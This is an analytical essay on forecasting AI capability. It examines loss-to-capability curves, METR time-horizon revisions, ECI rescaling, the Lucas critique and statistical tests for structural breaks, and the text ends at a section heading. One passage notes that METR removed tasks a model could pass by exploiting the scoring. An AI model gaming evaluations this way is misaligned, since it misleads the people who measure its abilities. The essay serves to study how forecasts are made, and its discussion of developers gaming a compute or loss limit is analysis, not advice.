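OpenAI's models illustrate the effect of changing the later stages. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports their pretraining losses, measured on text from the company's own code. 机器之心 compares these losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

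| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely moved. The clearest explanation of why the line from June 2024 failed so badly is that large-scale RL later shifted the relationship between pretraining and capability. Whether that counts as a shift depends on what the horizontal axis measures. If F includes compute for RL, some of the jump is movement along a new curve that developers had hardly begun to climb.

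The laboratories made the change at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 acceleration in record ECI scores came from OpenAI's models. The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, and the industry's record followed whichever company was ahead. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same turn to RL, made later. The rival explanation is that AI systems now speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much they do, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

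OpenAI's losses also contain a more recent bend, in February 2026, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found by fitting two line segments in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. A forecaster who attributes all of the acceleration to faster algorithmic progress would expect the faster decline to continue.

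gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a duller account. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem it applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of compute to a few models in quick succession. If so, the bend is largely a delayed catch-up, and the steep slope should not last. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raises a similar possibility about Anthropic's Mythos model. Its price, about five times higher, hints at an unusually large increase in compute, which would bring future gains forward without raising the long-run rate. The shape could even be an artefact of measurement. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that worry from the philosopher Toby Ord and doubts it, while noting that OpenAI admits to having little test text.

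According to 机器之心's report of METR's analysis, the ECI has not sped up nearly as much as the improvement in OpenAI's loss. Anyone who had fitted capability to loss before 2026 and held the curve fixed would have forecast a much larger jump in capability.

### The Lucas critique

Curves can also shift because people react to how others use them. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government forecasting in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists fitted relationships to past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the fitted parameters reflect people's decisions, which depend on the policies they expect. In the notation used here, θ depends on the policy rule λ and should be written θ(λ). For example, surprise inflation may lead firms to hire more workers. Once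 a government adopts inflation as its policy, firms and workers expect it and build it into wages, and the extra hiring disappears.

AI laboratories react to benchmarks, but that alone does not make the critique apply. If developers have been training towards well-known tests all along, with similar effort, the fitted slope already reflects the effect of that behaviour. The line fitted in August 2025 forecast record scores well for ten months, although every developer knew which benchmarks the public watched. The parameters should shift when developers change what they aim for.

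The move to reasoning models provides some evidence of such a change. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of capability and did not find it on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that recent RL training has not focused on. This is consistent with laboratories having directed their new method at mathematics and coding, so that progress sped up mostly there. However, one benchmark is weak evidence, and WeirdML's shallow slope makes a change of pace harder to detect.

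The critique applies more directly to proposals to use a curve as a rule. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replies that the limit would change what the loss means. A developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, because no customer pays for a low loss. To lower a model's ECI score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. A limit would also push laboratories towards smaller base models with heavier RL, which yield more capability for a given loss. A curve from loss to capability fitted before the limit would then underestimate the capability of models built under the limit. No laboratory has yet trained under such a limit, so the size of the effect is unknown,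 but the table above shows that such an effect is possible. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

Compute thresholds have a related weakness. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. Kaplan attributes this to more efficient training, not to any attempt to avoid the law. The relationship between compute and capability therefore moved for technical reasons, without the change in behaviour that Lucas described. More efficient training would also make it easier for a developer to avoid the threshold deliberately.

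Lucas proposed building forecasts on relationships that policy changes do not affect, which in economics meant people's preferences and the available technology. The nearest equivalent in AI is a scaling curve for a fixed training recipe, since no law or benchmark changes the loss that a given architecture reaches with given data and compute. A trend in record scores also depends on what laboratories choose to train for and how much they spend on it, and both can change as soon as incentives do.

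## Whether the measuring scale has stayed the same

A trend can bend because evaluators have revised the scores, even when the AI models and the way developers train them have not changed. New tasks, new test software or a corrected statistical method can change the score of a model released years ago.

Many revisions to the scale leave a trend's doubling time unchanged. For example, converting every time horizon from minutes to hours divides them all by 60. This lowers each point on a logarithmic plot by the same amount, so the fitted line moves down but keeps its slope. The doubling time changes only if a revision multiplies the time horizons of early and late models by different factors.

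### Time Horizon 1.1

METR's January 2026 revision changed its estimates for different models by different factors. METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the scoring. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It then re-estimated 14 of its 33 models.

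| Model | Released | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | Mar 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November version | Nov 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Two of these models show the effect on the trend. OpenAI released GPT-5 877 days after the first GPT-4. On the old estimates, the time horizon grew 26-fold between them, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. On the new estimates, it grew 61-fold, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days.

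METR's fits to all the available models moved in a similar way, except over the full period.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite (days) | Doubling time, new suite (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Comparing METR's new doubling time of 89 days with the earlier seven months mixes two changes. The number of doublings a year rises from 1.9 to 4.1, but about two-thirds of that increase comes from leaving out the models before 2024, which already lowers the old suite's doubling time to 109 days. The remaining third comes from the revision. Some readers took the update as news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, describes METR's much faster estimates of progress as the most relevant news.

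The full-period doubling time stayed at 196 days partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new ones. Running those models again would have required large changes to the software through which a model uses tools. These three oldest points strongly affect the slope. The GPT-4 estimates near the middle fell and the latest ones rose, so the line kept its slope but fitted slightly worse. If the new tasks would also have lowered the three oldest estimates, as they lowered GPT-4's, the full-period doubling time would be shorter too. METR accepts that it can't directly compare growth under the two suites over the whole period.

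The change of software explains little of the shift. METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, and each model's time horizon was nearly the same in both. For example, o3 got 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. On the old tasks, though, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. METR attributes most of the shift to the change in tasks and to random variation between runs.

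It might seem reassuring that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies inside the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days. However, METR computes such an interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs, so the interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. The new suite still contains 155 of the 170 original tasks, some of them altered. The two estimates therefore share much of their error, and should differ by less than two independent estimates would. The variance of the gap between them is

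s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in each estimate) and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the published ranges are 95% intervals, the standard errors are about 0.126 and 0.104 in natural logarithms, and the gap between 165 and 131 days is 0.234. With independent errors, the gap is only 1.4 times its own standard error. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, it is 3.1 times, which is hard to put down to chance.

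METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so have a slightly different trend. If so, 165 and 131 days are both reasonable estimates, but of slightly different quantities. A forecaster who used the first figure in December 2025 and the second in February 2026 had no new evidence that AI was progressing faster.

### Longer tasks

Even the enlarged suite soon became too easy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The model failed so few tasks that the suite could barely distinguish it from a much stronger or weaker one. METR also had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks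 and used estimates for the others.

Near the top of the suite, small choices in the analysis start to affect the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the example of a mistake in regularisation, the penalty that keeps fitted parameters from taking extreme values. Correcting it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so recent models lost up to six weeks of apparent progress relative to a model whose estimate did not change.

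The November 2026 suite, TH2, which has longer tasks, gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as both improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". The 110-day figure lies between the previous suite's 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The tasks changed along with the models, so it would be a mistake to read the new figure as a slowdown from 89 days or a speed-up from 131.

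A trend across two suites also depends on how the analyst joins them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the time horizon doubles every four months, but a new suite gives any model a time horizon 1.5 times as long as the old suite would. If an analyst compares a model measured only on the old suite with one released two years later and measured only on the new suite, the six true doublings appear as 6.6, and the doubling time appears to be 3.6 months. An offset of this size is realistic, because GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by slightly more than a factor of 1.5 between METR's first two suites. If the same models attempt both sets of tasks, the analyst can measure the offset and remove it, though this works less well when the offset differs between weak and strong models, as it did in January.

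### Errors in the human times

The time horizon also depends on the human completion times being right. METR's averages leave out people who worked for hours and then failed. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, took failed attempts into account. This raised AI time horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changed the doubling time. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

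This combination is expected if the errors affect all models by roughly the same factor. It supports forecasts of the growth rate more than forecasts of a date. Suppose a policy takes effect when the time horizon reaches 40 hours. A 2.3-fold error in the estimated time horizon equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts the forecast date by about five months at 131 days per doubling.

ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, though METR's public data do not allow anyone to test this. If it did, the human times on hard tasks are too short compared with those on easy tasks. Correcting them would lengthen the newest models' time horizons most and so shorten the doubling time.

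Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that a task has a duration only for a person of given ability. Lewis recalls that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. Lewis therefore expects problems when METR extends the scale to longer tasks, because different people will have timed the new tasks and the old ones.

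### Equal multiples and unequal gains

Even with perfect human times, doubling a time horizon need not mean the same gain everywhere on the scale. METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The simpler of their two statistical models has the form

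log(p / (1 − p)) = A − β f(log₂ t)

where p is the probability of success, t the human time, A the AI model's ability, and β a slope shared by all AI models. The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's approach makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve joined from several pieces, and required only that it never fall. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI model without improving its predictions. By sharing one spline, Nguyen and Fithian could estimate its shape from all the models at once.

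The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the spline was not just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it on four-fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and predicted the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every fifth. The spline did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters. For most individual models the difference was too uncertain to count as evidence, so the evidence for the spline comes from the pooled results.

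Steady progress can look like acceleration across a range where difficulty rises slowly with human time. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where it adds only a quarter of a unit. Suppose also the best AI's ability grows by one unit every six months.

| Month | Ability | Time horizon | Doublings in the past six months |
|---|---|---|---|
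| 0 | 0 | 30 seconds | |
| 6 | 1 | 1 minute | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 18 | 3 | 32 minutes | 4 |
| 24 | 4 | 64 minutes | 1 |
| 30 | 5 | 128 minutes | 1 |

Growth in ability never speeds up, but the time horizon's doubling time falls from six months to six weeks and then returns to six months. A forecaster at month 18 who fits a line to the last six months would predict eight more doublings by month 30, giving a time horizon of about 137 hours, when the true figure is about two hours. A fixed fit from the first year would predict only 16 minutes, because it misses the jump.

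Real AI models crossed the band between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. The apparent acceleration of 2024 falls in that period, but the flat stretch probably doesn't explain it, because it has little effect on METR's published estimates. METR's method uses a model's results on every task, not only those near its time horizon, and a straight line fits the whole suite well enough to give accurate ability estimates. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their own ability estimates and compared them with the logarithms of METR's time horizons, the two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is perfect agreement).

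Between 2 and 30 minutes, METR's numbers are therefore less accurate as literal task lengths than as a measure of ability. Time horizons re-estimated with the spline would contain the distortion in the table, so a forecaster who wants to know the pace of progress would do better to extrapolate the ability scores. The agreement may not continue. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the conversion from human time to difficulty could have new flat or steep stretches beyond the roughly 30 hours that the tasks covered, and that checks assuming a straight line would miss them.

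### Revisions of the ECI

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, doesn't use human task times, which can be wrong, but its scores change from one version to the next. Lewis recalls that GPT-5 scored 2.7 when the index began. It now scores 150, only because the scale's zero and unit changed. Revisions matter when they affect models unevenly. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 153.99 to 153.06, which equals about 24 days of progress at 14 points a year.

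How much a revised score changes a forecast depends on the model's position in the fit. Gemini 3 Pro is the first of the six scores in the rolling fit of June 2026. Restoring its earlier score, with the other five unchanged, lowers that line's slope from 17.4 points a year to 16.3. In the expanding fit, it is near the middle of 13 scores, and the same change leaves the slope at 14.2. Fits to short windows are therefore more sensitive to revisions as well as to noise.

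Such revisions will continue because each model has results on only a minority of the benchmarks behind the index. A forecaster can limit the problems they cause by saving the version of the index used for each forecast. To check a forecast later, the forecaster can refit the old line to the new version, using the same models as before, to separate the forecast error from the revision.

### One artefact in two indices

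Both the ECI and METR's time horizon began rising faster in 2024. Lewis argues that the same measurement artefact may explain both changes, in which case the agreement between the two measures would be weaker evidence of a real acceleration than usual.

The argument depends on a test's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates slightly stronger models from slightly weaker ones. If the harder tests discriminate more sharply than the easier ones, and the fitted curve doesn't fully account for this, then models improving at a constant pace will seem to speed up when they reach the harder tests.

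METR's suite combines short tasks, each a single step of software work, with a larger set of long ones. The short tasks make up roughly the easiest 25%. Lewis plots the share of tasks solved against release date and finds a bend at about 25%, where models move from the short tasks to the long ones. There is reason to expect the long tasks to separate models of different ability more sharply. If a task needs n steps in a row to succeed, and each succeeds with probability q, the chance of completing it is qⁿ. Raising q from 0.90 to 0.95 raises success on a one-step task by 5 percentage points, but raises success on a 20-step task from 12% to 36%. The gain is also larger on the log-odds scale that METR's curve uses, at 1.4 for the 20-step task and 0.75 for the one-step task.

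Lewis also points out that changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%. The logistic curve has a single slope, but success rates decline gradually on short tasks and steeply on long ones. Removing the short failures makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. That better results lower the estimate suggests that one slope does not suit the whole suite.

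In the ECI, new benchmarks play the same role as the long tasks. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are especially good at these subjects, so the new benchmarks may have tilted the index towards those models' strengths just as the models arrived. WeirdML serves as a rough control because it is a single test with low discrimination, and progress on it did not accelerate, which fits this argument.

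The best reply is that Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's slope along with its difficulty, so the fit may already correctly account for sharper tests. Lewis concedes this, and adds that old benchmarks might seem less sharp only because recent models score near the maximum on them. The remaining dispute is over whether all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. The fit can separate sharper tests from faster progress only if they do, and Lewis doubts this.

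Nguyen and Fithian's models, like METR's, use one slope β for every task, so the agreement between the two sets of estimates does not settle whether the scale has stayed the same. WeirdML doesn't settle this either, because Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect most changes of pace. The pace on WeirdML may also have stayed steady for the reason already mentioned, that developers aimed reinforcement learning at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

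The timing at different companies is harder to explain with Lewis's argument. If the bend came only from the tests, each company's trend should bend at the same level of capability. But nostalgebraist observed that Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025, when its models were far above the level at which OpenAI's trend had steepened. A weaker version of the argument could still be true, in which a change in training sped up progress and the choice of new tests exaggerated the effect.

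A more direct test would be to refit the ECI using only the benchmarks that existed before 2024 and check whether the bend remains. Lewis decided against this because the data are already sparse, and removing so many results could hide a real acceleration as easily as a false one.

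## The case for holding the curve fixed, and its limits

Compute, training methods and tests have all changed since forecasters began fitting curves to AI scores, but many forecasters keep an old curve when a new score doesn't fit it. They defend this on four grounds: the noise in recent scores, the long record of steady trends, the process behind the growth, and the value of forecasts that can be proved wrong.

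### Noise in a short window

AI models' scores scatter around the trend, so a slope fitted to a few recent scores reflects that scatter as well as the pace of progress. Any error in the slope causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast extends. The old slope may be outdated, but replacing it makes the forecast worse if the chance error in the new estimate is larger than the actual change in pace.

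Statisticians describe the choice between a fixed and an updated curve as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error a method makes on average, such as the error from an outdated slope. Variance measures how widely the method's estimates would scatter if the random errors in the data were different. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so a slightly biased estimate can be more accurate overall than an unbiased one with high variance.

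The variance of a slope follows from the least-squares formula. Let Sxx stand for Σ(x − x̄)², the spread of the release dates. If each score is a + bx + ε, the estimated slope is

b̂ = b + Σ(x − x̄)ε / Sxx

If the errors ε are independent with standard deviation σ, each of them adds (x − x̄)²σ² / Sxx² to the variance of b̂. These terms sum to σ² / Sxx, so the standard error of the slope is

σ / √Sxx

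When models come out at a steady rate, halving the window multiplies this standard error by about 2.8, because the window then contains half as many scores, spread over half as much time.

For the 13 record ECI scores up to June 2026, σ is about 1.16 points and Sxx is 3.39 with dates in years, so the slope's standard error is 0.63 points a year. The last six scores span less than seven months, which reduces Sxx to 0.225 and raises the standard error to 2.45. Their slope of 17.4 points a year was 3.2 above the 13-score slope. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the pace had never changed, so a forecaster in June 2026 could not tell the faster slope from chance.

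We can use the same figures to work out how large a change must be before refitting helps. Suppose the pace changed by δ points a year just before the six-score window, and an old line with a standard error of 0.63 misses the change completely. The old slope's expected squared error is δ² + 0.63², and the new slope's is 2.45². The new slope has the smaller expected error only if δ is more than about 2.4 points a year.

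METR's estimates show the same contrast between short and long windows. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gave a doubling time of 104 days for models from 2024, and a revised version gives 143 days. The estimate for the period since 2019 changed much less, from 212 to 207 days.

However, failing to detect a change is weak evidence that none occurred. If the pace had risen by 3 points a year, a test on six scores would have detected the rise at the usual 5% significance level only about a quarter of the time, so a forecaster who waits for significance will at first miss most changes of that size. The score of 174 in November suggests that the faster slope in June may have been partly real.

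A defender of the old line can answer that the argument holds even if the pace changes, as long as any change is probably smaller than the noise. Whether that is likely depends on how often large changes happen. Epoch AI's slopes, 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for models with it, differ by more than three times the break-even amount, so noise is no reason to keep the old line after a change that large.

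### The record of long trends

If a trend has continued through several changes of method, the next change is less likely to break it. METR's time horizon is the main example in AI. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, developers went from plain text predictors to chat models and then to models trained to reason and use tools. The time horizon rose from 2 seconds to 59 minutes, nearly 11 doublings, and stayed fairly close to a single exponential curve.

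Kwa and colleagues at first measured only nine models, from 2023 and 2024, whose time horizons doubled about every six months. Only two of the nine came from 2023, and the 2024 models alone suggested a doubling every three months, so the team judged that no extrapolation would be robust. They then wrote 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, short enough to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. The models from 2023 to 2025, tested without these short tasks, gave a doubling time of 191 days, compared with 212 days for the full series. Extrapolated back over the four years before 2023, the two rates differ by less than one doubling.

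Older technologies provide many more cases. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested forecasting formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before a chosen past date and then forecasting the later years. A formula in which cost falls exponentially over time did nearly as well as the best one. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% for each further year of forecast horizon. For example, using data ending in 2009, they forecast that home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

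One formula with more parameters was dropped because it fitted past data well but forecast badly. This is overfitting, in which a flexible curve follows the noise in the data it was fitted to.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made 8,212 hindcasts for 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If s is the typical size of a shock, k the forecast horizon in years and m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, the expected squared error is

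s²(k + k²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. The typical error of a ten-year forecast is 5.5s with m = 5 and 4.0s with m = 16. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives, because good years tended to follow good years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that correlation, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly all forecast horizons up to 20 years. They used one value of the correlation for every technology, since separate estimates from such short series would have been too noisy.

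Forecasts became more accurate as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window that could be tested widely. If trends had often broken, old data would have hurt accuracy more. But both studies re-estimated the trend at each date they forecast from, so their results support extending a constant rate over many years more than they support ignoring new data.

METR's own trend is the most direct counterexample. METR warned in its original post that recent data might predict better than data from before 2024, and Kwa and colleagues calculated that using only 2024 and 2025 data would bring the forecast date for month-long tasks forward by about 2.5 years. METR changed the tasks in its January 2026 update, so the original suite allows a cleaner comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a time horizon of 289 minutes on that suite.

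| Doubling time used | Time horizon expected from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes |
|---|---|
| 212 days (2019 to early 2025) | 144 minutes |
| 143 days (2024 models, revised version) | 222 minutes |
| 104 days (2024 models, first version) | 364 minutes |

The two short-window estimates disagreed, but both were closer to the actual result than the long trend, which was too low by a factor of two after nine months.

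The technology studies may also be a poor guide to something that improves as fast as AI. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. The size of a typical yearly shock, s, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, with both measured in natural logarithms. At a doubling time of 212 days, the time horizon improves by 1.19 a year on this scale, faster than any technology they studied. Extrapolating their relation to that rate gives an s of 0.93, so a typical shock would multiply or divide the time horizon by 2.5 in one year. Nagy and colleagues also found that information technologies, which are the most similar to AI in their data, have improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

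Selection bias is a smaller problem. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full series. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies these would be. But Nagy and colleagues did not require costs to fall and still found them forecastable.

The best defence of the curve's record is that the time horizon has kept growing roughly exponentially since 2024, though faster. This supports the shape of the curve but not its old slope, and forecasts of the time horizon depend heavily on the slope. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving every measured time horizon would delay the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

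### Why growth might stay exponential

A long record is more convincing if something explains it. One explanation builds a straight line out of techniques that each run out. A new technique brings slow gains at first, then fast ones, and finally almost none, which makes an S-curve. If each technique multiplies capability by a similar amount, and successors arrive at regular intervals before their predecessors fade, the stacked S-curves add up to nearly steady exponential growth:

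log₂ h(t) = Σ g / (1 + e^(−(t − jd)/w))

The sum is over techniques, numbered by j. A new technique arrives every d years and eventually adds g doublings, and w determines how gradually it takes effect. The average pace is therefore g/d doublings a year.

Suppose each technique adds three doublings and a new one arrives every two years. If a technique takes 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90% of its gain, the pace stays between 1.3 and 1.7 doublings a year, and a forecaster with noisy data would see a straight line. If it takes only 1.1 years, the pace varies between 0.4 and 3.0 doublings a year.

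Kwa and colleagues sampled 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model kept repeating an action that had already failed. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1, a reasoning model, were of this kind. By then, most of the possible gain from learning not to repeat mistakes had been made, so later progress had to come from elsewhere. In half of its failures o1 gave up too early, which gave developers an obvious next problem to work on, though the tasks o1 failed were also harder than those GPT-4 failed.

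The stacking argument assumes a regular supply of new techniques, which is what it needs to explain. If the next technique never comes in the smoother example, the pace is still 1.6 doublings a year, instead of 1.7, when the last technique is halfway through its gain. A year later the pace is half its normal level, and after another year it is about 0.1 doublings a year. The smooth past trend gives almost no warning of this slowdown. Defenders can point out that thousands of researchers work on many techniques at once and look harder when progress slows. This makes a long gap less likely, but past scores alone cannot establish that research works this way.

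Another explanation relies on a single stable process. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers whether an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human. Success would then decay like a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/h)

The failure rate per minute of human task time is 0.693/h, where h is the 50% time horizon in minutes. Cutting that rate by the same percentage every year therefore makes the time horizon grow exponentially. Developers might achieve these cuts if the failure rate fell as a power of training compute, since they have increased compute exponentially.

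Nagy and colleagues found the same pattern in technology costs. Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production, performed best in their tests. Production usually grew exponentially, so cost also fell exponentially over time. Their data contained too few exceptions to show which relationship would still hold if production growth changed.

If AI failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, its 50% time horizon would be 3.1 times as long as its 80% one, but Kwa and colleagues found in METR's results that it was four to six times as long. Large differences between tasks in the risk of failure per minute would explain the larger gap. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks become hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so the rate can't be the same at every task length.

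The link between compute and time horizon predicts least accurately. From GPT-2 to early 2025, compute for the leading models grew at least 10,000-fold, or 13.3 doublings, while the time horizon grew by 10.8 doublings, so the time horizon rose roughly as compute to the power 0.8. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, five times GPT-4's compute, should have a time horizon of about 20 minutes. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that, and leading models of that year manage tasks of many hours. A wider measure of inputs might restore the relationship, but a forecaster would then need to predict those inputs.

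Even an exponential curve that correctly describes growth so far might eventually stop fitting. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to match experts on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers ever build such an AI, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

### Forecasts that can fail

A curve written down in advance gives definite predictions that anyone can score later. If the forecaster refits after every surprise and reports only the latest line, readers can't see the earlier misses. The rolling fit from June 2026 was 3.7 points below Claude Fable 5.2's score. Adding that score to the window, dropping the oldest one and excluding Astra raises the slope from 17.4 to 21.2 points a year, and the new line passes within a point of Fable 5.2's score.

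Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the lack of resolved forecasts among AI forecasting's main weaknesses and recommend systematically comparing predictions with outcomes. One such comparison, *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, concludes that the technology predictions of MIT's *Technology Review* were poor.

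But a forecaster who saves every dated forecast can refit the curve to the newest data and remain just as accountable. Farmer and Lafond refitted their trend for each date they forecast from, and they could still score thousands of forecasts because they fixed the rule for refitting and compared each forecast with what happened.

This objection refutes the claim that only a fixed curve can be scored. The remaining concern is that forecasters are free to choose how they refit the curve. METR's doubling time depends heavily on the starting year, and a forecaster who picks that year after seeing the latest score can explain almost anything. Fixing the starting year or window length in advance removes that freedom. Sarma and colleagues also recommend naming in advance the events that would force a reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own.

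The choice of which results to count matters too. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding, fits a time-horizon trend only to models released before what it calls the coding-agent break, then compares the trend with later models. This is a proper out-of-sample test, but it follows METR's rule of excluding models with time horizons above 16 hours, which are the ones most likely to lie far above the line.

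### Conditions for keeping the curve

A fixed curve is easiest to defend when the forecast period is short compared with the time between structural breaks. If breaks occur at random, once every M years on average, the chance of no break during a k-year forecast is e^(−k/M). With a break every three years on average, that chance is 85% for a six-month forecast and 51% for a two-year one. AI data cover too few years to estimate M reliably, though Epoch AI dates accelerations in both the ECI and the time horizon to 2024.

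A fixed curve also holds only if inputs such as training compute keep growing as they did before. Kwa and colleagues doubted whether the industry could expand training compute by many more orders of magnitude within five years. They also said that training models to act as agents might have given a one-time boost. Either a compute limit or the end of that boost could slow the trend, although they thought agent training was more likely to raise the growth rate than to lower it.

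The measure must be the same at both ends of the forecast, or the forecaster needs models scored on both versions.

Saturation limits how long any one measure remains useful. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. As models approach the ceiling, a fixed line fitted to their scores will predict gains that the test cannot measure, even if the models keep improving.

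Finally, there should be no new feedback through which the thing being forecast changes its own rate of growth. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured, the leading time horizon would have grown from Claude Opus 4.6's roughly 12 hours in February 2026 to 24 hours in late May and 48 hours in September. A forecaster who fixes a curve in December 2026 therefore can't assume that this condition holds.

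## How to test whether a curve still holds

A forecaster can check some of these conditions against the scores. Every test described here compares the errors around a curve with the errors expected if nothing had changed. The tests differ in whether the forecaster must specify a break date in advance, and in whether they use a finished series or new scores as they arrive.

### A break at a known date

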